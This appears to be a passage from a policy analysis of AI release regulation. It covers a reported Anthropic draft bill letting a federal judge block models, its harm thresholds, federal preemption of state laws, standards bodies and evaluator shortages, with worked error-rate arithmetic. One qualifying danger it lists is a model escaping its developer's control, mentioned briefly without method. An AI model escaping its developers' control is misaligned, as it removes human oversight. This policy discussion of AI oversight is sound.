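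TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes an Anthropic draft bill, obtained by Politico in October, that would have a federal judge in Washington decide whether to stop a model's release. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models. An evaluator who found a catastrophic risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department would then take the evidence to the judge.

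The government could block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. TechSpot mocked the thresholds for implying that harm just below them would be acceptable.

That criticism is a little unfair, because nobody can predict a model's death toll precisely enough to distinguish 49 deaths from 51. In practice, the judge would decide whether the model could cause a disaster at all. The restriction to three kinds of danger is more important, because it excludes everyday harms such as a chatbot encouraging delusions. SB 53 also excludes these harms.

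Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a far more drastic measure, a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to 20 years for developers who violate it. The White House, by contrast, recommended in March that Congress override state AI laws. Gallagher points out that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks to replace them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress followed the recommendation, the legal duties that California and New York have created could disappear, leaving large American developers bound only by the EU's rules and their own promises.

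Someone would also have to write the standards. Gallagher's model is accounting, where a specialist nonprofit body writes the rules that American companies must follow and a federal regulator oversees that body. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government would decide what results it wanted and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Under either arrangement, companies would no longer be checked against rules they wrote themselves. Neither kind of body exists yet for AI, and competing licensed bodies would need close supervision because developers would prefer the most lenient one.

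### Too few evaluators, too much delay, too much power

The most practical objection is that there may not be enough competent evaluators. Six companies agreed on 3 December to hire auditors within four weeks, but only a few organisations have experience of testing the most advanced models. Even those organisations are short of time. Apollo Research, for example, had three days to test Astra. A law that required thorough outside testing before every release would either slow the industry down or leave some of the testing to people who didn't know what to look for.

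The Anthropic draft would let developers pay evaluators as long as this didn't affect the evaluators' independence, but an evaluator who blocks a client's most valuable product may not get the next contract. Funding evaluators through a levy on all developers, with a public body assigning them, would avoid this conflict of interest.

One drawback of delaying releases is that most of the models an evaluator stopped might be safe. Suppose, hypothetically, that developers release 60 advanced models in a year and three are dangerous. If evaluators object to 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, they would object on average to 2.7 dangerous models and 5.7 safe ones, so about two-thirds of their objections would be mistaken.

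A judge could correct many of those mistakes. If judges upheld nine in ten of the correct objections and one in five of the mistaken ones, they would block an average of 2.4 dangerous models and 1.1 safe ones. But slightly more of the dangerous models would get through, and every case would take time. A company could also launch while the judge was still reading the evidence, unless the law made it wait. A required wait would be easiest to justify where the harm would be irreversible.

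A government that can stop a release could abuse that power by blocking a model from a company whose chief executive had criticised the president, or by letting a friendlier company's model through on weaker evidence. This is a realistic concern in the US because Basu describes Amodei as a "bogeyman" to the president's supporters. A court hearing, published reasons and a short list of permitted grounds would make it harder to block a model for political reasons.

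These safeguards would do less about an official who had good evidence and chose not to act. Under the Anthropic draft, no federal department or agency other than the Commerce Department could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. If the Commerce Department ignored an alarming report about a favoured company, the judge would never see it. Letting the evaluator take the case to court after a fixed number of days would reduce that risk.
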